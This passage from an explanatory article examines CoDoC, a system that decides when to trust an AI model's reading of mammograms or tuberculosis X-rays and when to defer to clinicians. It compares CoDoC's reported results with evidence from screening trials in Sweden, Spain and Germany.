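| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 154 | 1,830 | 1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, fewer false positives | 64.4% | 96.5% | 147 | 890 | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with first reader, fewer missed cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 113 | 2,090 | 0.34 |
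| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 134 | 990 | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, fewer false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% | 131 | 790 | 0.7 |
| CoDoC with double reading, fewer missed cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% | 120 | 1,250 | – |

The sixth row shows the strongest result. Compared with double reading, CoDoC produced about 200 fewer false positives and missed about as many cancers, with a third of the reading. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the reported specificities imply about 20%. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that CoDoC achieved this without missing any true positives, which can only mean that it missed no more than double reading did. Some of the 131 cancers were probably not yet visible at the time of the scan.

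Other claims depend on a generous definition of "non-inferior", which allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. In the last row, CoDoC found 14 more cancers than double reading at "non-inferior" specificity, but produced about a quarter more false positives. The paper also describes CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading at 15% of one reader's workload. That version produced about 100 fewer false positives than double reading but missed about 13 more cancers.

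CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. In this group, the model had much lower specificity than the reader. CoDoC made up most of the difference but still did worse than the reader.

A test at a New York hospital used a different manufacturer's model, which was much weaker than the radiologists, with a specificity of 70.0% compared with their 84.5%. CoDoC raised specificity to 90.9%, which means about 640 false positives in 7,074 exams instead of the radiologists' 1,090, and radiologists read fewer than half of the exams. CoDoC could exceed the radiologists' specificity only if the model cleared healthy women whom they would have recalled. A model with poor overall accuracy can therefore still reduce errors if its score indicates where it is right. Sensitivity was 96.7% both with CoDoC and for the radiologists alone, but this figure is uncertain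 because the test half of the data contained only about 30 cancers.

### Tuberculosis and the limits of a single score

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people who visited three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Everyone had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, which looks for the bacterium's genetic material in sputum. Clinics can save money by using the X-ray to decide who needs the Xpert test. Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on half the data and tested it on the other half, with five commercial models. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

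| Commercial model | Sensitivity, alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

CoDoC helped model 3 most. False positives fell from 373 to 323 per 1,000 people without tuberculosis, but missed cases rose from 103 to 108 per 1,000 people with it. Radiologists had to read about one X-ray in four. For models 1 and 2, CoDoC cut false positives by about 8% and 5%, respectively.

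Models 4 and 5 also gained specificity, but they lost a percentage point or more of sensitivity, and Dvijotham and colleagues count neither as an improvement. To test whether CoDoC was the cause, they allowed it up to ten deferral ranges and fitted it directly on the test cases. Even this rule, which no real deferral system could match, hardly beat the two models alone. Deferral can reduce errors only where the clinician does better than the model, and for these models that was true in almost no score range.

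This limit applies to rules that use only the score, and more information can make deferral more selective. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave a deferral system estimates of diagnostic uncertainty. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients, while a version without those estimates deferred 69% to reach the same accuracy score.

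### What past records leave untested

All of CoDoC's results come from historical records. The clinicians gave their opinions before CoDoC existed, and the researchers assumed they would have given the same ones if CoDoC had deferred the cases to them.

Once the model is in use, a radiologist who receives only deferred scans sees harder scans on average, with a different share of cancers, and may read them differently. In the three-range example, deferral would have no benefit if the clinician's error rate in the middle range rose from 12% to 25%.

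*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how AI output can affect radiologists' work. In the study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, radiologists could choose to use a viewer that tagged low-scoring scans as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on others, although the tagged scans were probably easier. If a radiologist cleared a scan with a very high score, the viewer showed an alert. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues could not yet determine how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

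A change in the patient population can also make the learned ranges wrong. CoDoC worked at an American screening centre where the mammography model had become less accurate, but it had first learned from 8,783 local cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold for Google's mammography system had to be reset because the data shifted when the system ran at 12 British sites. The sites didn't use its output in patient care, so the shift harmed no one.

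Updates to the model cause a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. A deferral rule fitted to the old scores could therefore send the wrong cases to clinicians. A hospital that has kept its images can run the new model on old cases and refit CoDoC, because the recorded opinions and outcomes stay the same. The German study's models changed three times in about 20 months, so hospitals might have to refit often.

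### Trials in working screening programmes

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening required 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers than standard double reading.

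*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final result. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but the reduction could be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

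Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening detected more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, this increase alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the trial's sensitivity figure doesn't measure this.

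MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can decide which scans need a second radiologist. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test whether a hospital can accept a model's answer without any reader. It also did not test learned deferral, because the cut-off did not come from comparing the model's errors with the radiologists'. MASAI assigned two radiologists to the scans with the highest scores, whereas CoDoC can accept the model's positive answer on such scans with none. The trial also can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks on the images.

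*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that came closer to deferral. The trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, scans the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy reduced workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but it also recalled 14.8% more women and failed the trial's test for recall. Every woman's scans also went through standard double reading, so no one depended on the model alone.

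Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of leaving low-scoring scans unread in Germany. Radiologists had found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal in the AI group, and accepting those tags automatically would have missed these cancers. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. These estimates are less certain than a randomised result because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and often switched to other software for suspicious scans, which the researchers had to correct for statistically.
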